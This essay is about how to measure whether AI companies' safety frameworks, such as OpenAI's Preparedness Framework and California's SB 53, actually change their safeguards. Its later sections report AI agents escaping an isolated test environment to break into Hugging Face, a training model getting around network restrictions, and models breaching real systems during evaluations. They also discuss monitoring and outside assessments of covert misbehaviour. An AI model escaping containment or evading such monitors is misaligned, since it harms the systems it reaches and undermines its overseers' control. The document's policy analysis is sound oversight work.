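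Courts have yet to settle whether a company's duty to comply covers only the document it designates as its legal framework. If so, the company can break its separate voluntary framework without violating that duty. A prosecutor could argue that the voluntary framework counts too, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases. The ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the designated document, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

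### A floor or a low ceiling

Anthropic argued that once the law requires these practices, companies can't abandon them "quietly". This is a fair description of SB 53, provided it means only that they can't do so in secret. A developer covered by the law can't delete its framework, stop publishing risk summaries or mislead the public about compliance without risking a penalty. As with Corvid's rule on staff testing, this protection can matter even where the law required nothing new at first.

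The fines are small, however. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine is less than a day's revenue. Downs and colleagues would expect penalties of that size to sustain only shallow commitments. A company may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine, especially if customers or investors care about its reputation for safety.

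The other complaint is that legislators have set the standard at a level companies find comfortable. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, in his experience of policy discussions, regulators care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody follows yet. He thought that a requirement to have a framework had become a substantial part of the most promising legislation, but that no law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

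If he is right, voluntary practice limits what the law can require for now. A company's voluntary framework then also matters because a safeguard adopted by one or two leading companies becomes easier to impose on all of them. This gives companies that dislike regulation a reason not to go first. And when a leading company weakens its own promises, as Anthropic did with the pause, legislators lose an example they could have cited.

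For Anthropic and OpenAI, the two state laws probably change reporting more than safeguards, and their main value is to make any retreat more visible. The laws require more change from a company with xAI's record in mid-2025. The EU Code could require more of every signatory because its standard rises with the best available practice, but only if the Commission is willing to tell a company that its framework isn't good enough, even when the company follows it faithfully.

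## Separating a framework's effect from other causes

A developer that switched on a filter in early 2026 may have done so because of its framework, California's new law, a worried customer, or an engineer who found a cheaper way to run it. Medical researchers separate such causes by randomly choosing which patients receive a treatment. Nobody randomly assigned frameworks to AI companies, and the next-best methods are also poorly suited to the industry.

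There are very few developers to compare, and all twelve companies on METR's list had published a framework within about eighteen months of Anthropic's first policy, which left hardly any comparable company without one. Models also change within months, so a developer might have needed stronger safeguards in 2025 than in 2024 under any policy. Because companies keep most of their plans secret, outsiders can seldom tell what a developer would have done without a framework.

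### What else could have caused a safeguard

At least six other causes can produce the same safeguard as a framework, and each tends to leave different traces.

| Rival cause | How it produces a safeguard | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Staff repair whatever failed | Work starts within days and covers the systems that failed |
| Customers | A large buyer makes protection a condition of a contract | The safeguard appears first in the product that the buyer uses |
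| Law | A statute requires the safeguard, or lawyers expect one to | Work follows the progress of a bill |
| Competitors | A company copies a rival or avoids looking worse than one | Several companies add the same thing within months |
| Staff pressure | Employees object or threaten to leave | Complaints come before the decision |
| Cheaper safeguards | A technique falls in price | Companies with and without frameworks adopt it soon afterwards |

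Developers can respond to a law before it is passed. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, one of them on safeguards against biological threats. A company that lobbies for a rule has good reason to prepare for it. Governments have also pressed all the leading developers at once. In October 2023 the UK Government published guidance urging them to set risk thresholds and matching safeguards in advance and to be ready to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within seven months. The same pressure could have led developers to adopt both the frameworks and the safeguards, in which case the two would appear together even if neither had caused the other.

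Competitors can also push the other way, as when a rival's launch tempted the invented developer Corvid to cut its testing short.

Some of these causes also work through a framework. An engineer who wins an argument by pointing to a clause in the framework is applying staff pressure, but she might have lost without the clause. A customer can ask whether a supplier follows its published rules only if the supplier has published some. An assessor who subtracted everything these causes achieved, rather than only what they would have achieved without the framework, would subtract part of the framework's own effect.

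### Four comparisons and their errors

The simplest method is to compare a developer's safeguards before and after it adopted a framework and attribute the whole change to the framework. This usually overstates the effect, because other influences on safeguards also change over that period. Anthropic, for example, activated ASL-3 twenty months after its first policy. Its models became far more capable in that time, and a careful company would have added protection anyway. The method understates the effect when a framework only kept safeguards from weakening.

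Comparing early adopters with late ones controls for changes that affected every company, such as a new filtering technique, but with so few companies, luck is hard to rule out. Suppose an assessor ranks three early adopters and three late ones by the strength of their safeguards, and the early adopters take the top three places. Even this result, the clearest possible, would happen by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Any less clear ranking would be much easier to explain by luck.

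The companies also need to have similarly capable models, because weaker models need fewer safeguards. There is no agreed scale for comparing capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and described it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

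A third design covers only the weeks around a particular event, such as the day a model reached a threshold. It is the best of the designs that use public evidence, because few other things change in so short a time. It fails when staff expected the event and started work early, because the work then seems to predate its cause. It also fails when two events coincide.

Insider testimony is the only direct evidence of why a company acted, but insiders know how things turned out and usually have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky was defending a new policy when he assessed the old one. Critics who have left a company may have the opposite bias. Even an honest witness who knows exactly why the company made a decision can only guess what colleagues would have decided without the framework.

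These errors don't all run in the same direction, so a conclusion supported by several study designs deserves more confidence than one supported by a single design. The case for attributing Anthropic's jailbreak-resistant classifiers to its framework was persuasive because the cost, the choice of models and the testimony all supported it.

### Whether rules constrain or screen

Companies decide for themselves whether to adopt a framework, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their safeguards. Statisticians call this *selection*. The same problem arises in the study of treaties. Beth Simmons studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. States that accepted the rule seldom imposed restrictions, and she concluded that the rule restrained them. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Jana von Stein,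 2005) re-examined her study for selection.

Von Stein pointed out that states tend to accept such a rule when they no longer expect to need restrictions. The treaty would then *screen* states, separating those that were going to behave well from the others, without *constraining* any of them. Once she allowed for what had led states to sign, the treaty seemed to constrain them much less. Simmons and a co-author replied with a different statistical method and still found an effect. Careful researchers with data on many states over many years disagreed about whether one rule had worked, so anyone studying only a dozen AI companies should expect to be less certain than either side was.

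Anthropic's framework seems, in some respects, to reflect caution the company already had. It withheld its first Claude model from the public before it had any policy, so it would probably have been more cautious than average without one. This may not matter to a hospital choosing between two suppliers, which may be content with a framework that only shows which supplier is more careful. A legislator deciding whether to require frameworks from every company should care only whether they constrain developers, because once every company must have one, having one no longer distinguishes the careful companies.

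Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical industry association introduced after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but during the study period the association had no explicit penalties for those that did not.

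King and Lenox used a public register of toxic emissions, to which American plants must report whether or not their owners belong to the association. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. They followed members and non-members from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part. The researchers found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

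An assessor who looked only at members could have seen their emissions fall and credited the programme. Members could be compared with non-members because the law required non-members to report the same figures in a register. AI developers have no such register, and those without frameworks tend to publish the least.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose an auditor scores every developer's safeguards from 0 to 100, and again two years later. Some developers adopted frameworks in between.

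| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Others | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Difference | 15 | 25 | 10 |

A before-and-after comparison of the adopters gives an effect of 30 points, but the other developers gained 20 points over the same period. Comparing the two groups at the end gives 25, but the adopters were already 15 points ahead at the start. The better estimate subtracts the other developers' gain from the adopters' gain, which gives 10 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the adopters would also have gained 20 points without frameworks.

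That assumption can fail in two ways. First, the other developers may have copied the adopters. If 8 of their 20 points came from copying, both groups would have gained only 12 without frameworks, and the true effect on the adopters is 18. Second, the adopters may have planned from the start to improve more than the others. If they would have gained 6 points more anyway, the true effect is 4.

| What the auditor can't see | Adopters' gain without frameworks | True effect on adopters |
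|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 |
| Others gained 8 points by copying | 12 | 18 |
| Adopters had 6 extra points planned | 26 | 4 |
| Both | 18 | 12 |

Imitation therefore lowers the estimate, and this kind of selection raises it. The error is the second number minus the first (6 − 8 = −2 in the last row), so the two effects could cancel and make the estimate correct by chance. Imitation may occur among real developers, since Anthropic believes that some rivals copied its classifiers.

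The estimate also depends on whether the auditor compares gains in points or in percentages. The adopters' score rose by 75 percent and the others' by 80 percent. If the adopters' score had grown by the same percentage as the others', it would have reached 72 without any framework, two points more than it did. The auditor can't tell from the scores which comparison is right, and with only two rounds of scoring can't check whether the groups had been improving at the same rate before anyone adopted a framework.

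### OpenAI between July and November 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Seventeen days later, on 7 August according to Infosecurity Magazine, it paused any work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did so because it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

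The table gives the most likely prompt for each step.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work below the new security standard and extended monitoring of Astra | The framework |
| By 18 August | Paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold | Both |
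| 1 September | Placed Astra at Critical | The framework |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A second incident |
| 28 September | Published guidelines on safety cases | The incidents and more capable models |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards from training to release | The same |

The best evidence that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework influenced the company is how it handled Astra. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans", and OpenAI applied them 25 days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company was repeating the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, and that Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's ordinary testing might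 therefore have flagged the model even if there had been no incidents that summer.

The scope of the new monitoring also suggests that the framework had an effect of its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI required monitoring for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol whenever reinforcement learning (training by reward) or an evaluation involves tools. For Astra it required monitoring of *all* use with tools, and it dated that extra rule to the finding of 7 August. A general reaction to the break-in would not explain why Astra got more monitoring than other models. The evidence on security is less clear, because OpenAI applied its strictest controls to every cyber-related workload as well as to Astra.

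Some planning also predates July. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that in December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models might pose a High risk, and was planning layers of safeguards and an advisory group of experienced security practitioners. This makes it less likely that every cybersecurity measure from August was a reaction to the incident.

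The first pause, by contrast, covered frontier models whatever threshold they had reached, and began immediately after the break-in. OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems so that a single failure would not give a model access to the internet. It conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The framework's rule on harmful actions by the model itself applied only before large-scale internal use, and its wording may not cover evaluations. An incident exposed the gap before anyone applied the framework to it.

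California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. If they hold up, they will be evidence that nearly three years under a framework had not made OpenAI secure its own tests. The suit can't explain the safeguards that OpenAI added in August, before it was filed, but fear of being sued might.

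### When two causes would each have been enough

The two-week training pause and the hold on the largest run look most like effects of a framework, but they are also the hardest steps to tie to a particular cause. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both developments together. According to The Free Press Journal, it said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach.

Suppose that either the framework or the incident would have been enough on its own to cause the pause. Removing just one of them would not have prevented it. The effect of each, measured as the difference it made, is therefore zero, even though together they plainly caused the pause. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. In such a case, the framework's measured effect in one summer is a poor guide to its effect in another. A framework that would have stopped training in a year without an incident is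 worth having, even if it made no difference in a year when an incident would have stopped training anyway.

It would help to compare OpenAI with a developer that had a similar incident but no such threshold, and Anthropic comes close. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did this even though its policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattack ability like OpenAI's, and in February it had dropped its promise to pause.

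So an incident was probably enough to make a leading developer stop some of its training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI would probably have stopped some of its own without a framework. The framework therefore gets less credit for the two-week pause. This matters less for the special treatment of Astra, which Anthropic's example can't explain. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic knew what OpenAI was doing and may have paused partly to avoid looking careless by comparison.

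Among OpenAI's pauses, the September one has the clearest cause. On 20 September a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OpenAI had a competitive reason not to pause. It later described the pause as costly and complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If Anthropic's six-week delay in November was unrelated to any incident, it is a better test of that company's own standards than its summer pauses.

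### A framework written after the practice

By August OpenAI's practice had moved ahead of its written framework. The company required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and wrote that this needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The September guidelines went further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

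*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, a colleague from another team writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This makes it harder to go ahead than under the Preparedness Framework, where the advisory group only makes recommendations. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

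The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and public use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still implementing its recommendations. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a working system built around alignment, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to IT之家, that system included a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

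OpenAI wrote in September that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", so by its own description the new text will codify what it already does. It had described the Preparedness Framework similarly in May, as intended partly "to reflect OpenAI's evolving practices". How an assessor judges the rewrite will depend heavily on the baseline date they choose. The new rules will look like a great advance on practice in early July 2026, but may look like no change from practice on the day before publication.

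Neither date is a good baseline for measuring the rewrite's depth, because incidents had already led OpenAI to do more without it. A later comparison would be more useful. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model runs it checked. Once the events of July are less fresh and a rival launches something better, cutting the monitoring would be an obvious way to save computing power. If the rewritten framework keeps the monitoring in place then, its effect will be whatever monitoring OpenAI would otherwise have cut.

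### Records that would settle more of this

The dated project records that could settle the open cases of 2025 would also help separate a framework's effect from other causes. If kept as a log, they should include each safeguard's expected cost and the models it covered. An auditor could then see whether OpenAI approved its two-week pause before or after 7 August. Companies could store the log so that nobody can alter it later. OpenAI already recommends write-once storage for its AI agents' transcripts, to make investigations reliable, and could use it for its managers' decisions too.

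Logs record what happened, so they don't show what a company would have done without its framework. Plans recorded before the company adopts the framework would help show that. Medical researchers register a trial's design before they see its results, which stops them from changing the question afterwards. Similarly, a developer could give a trusted third party a sealed list of the safeguards it intends to introduce over the next two years, then publish its framework. After two years, the third party would compare the list with the framework's rules and with what the company had done.

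The closest thing to such a plan so far is OpenAI's October 2023 statement for the British summit, in which the company said its coming framework would "complement and extend" its existing work on risk. The statement names some of that work but doesn't list what the company would have added without the framework. OpenAI could do better with its rewrite of the framework if it files a plan before the new text is final. A company could still add or omit items to make itself look better, and new dangers would make parts of the list obsolete, but staff would be less likely to misremember what they had intended.

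Outside assessors who work within companies could check both kinds of record. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched a pledge by Anthropic to admit independent evaluators with the access of employees. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a pilot with four organisations. Their assignments differ widely:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
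- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and is expected to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

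Observers disagree about what caused the pilot. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treated this as an admission that OpenAI had acted under political pressure it could not resist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot as something OpenAI did without being forced. OpenAI announced the pilot on the same day as California's lawsuit, but Transluce had dated its own announcement three days earlier, so at least that agreement was not a response to the filing.

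Commentators agree more widely that the access falls short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI was retreating from that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticised come largely from the announcements themselves. The article also noted that outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

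Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined. Apollo can confirm a fact about a model by running its own tests, but it usually can't use tests to confirm why a manager approved a safeguard. OpenAI can therefore most easily withhold evidence about the reasons for its decisions, which is also the evidence outsiders most lack.

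None of the four assignments includes finding out when OpenAI decided on a safeguard or why. Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo has access to records of how staff intervened during training, and those records presumably have dates.
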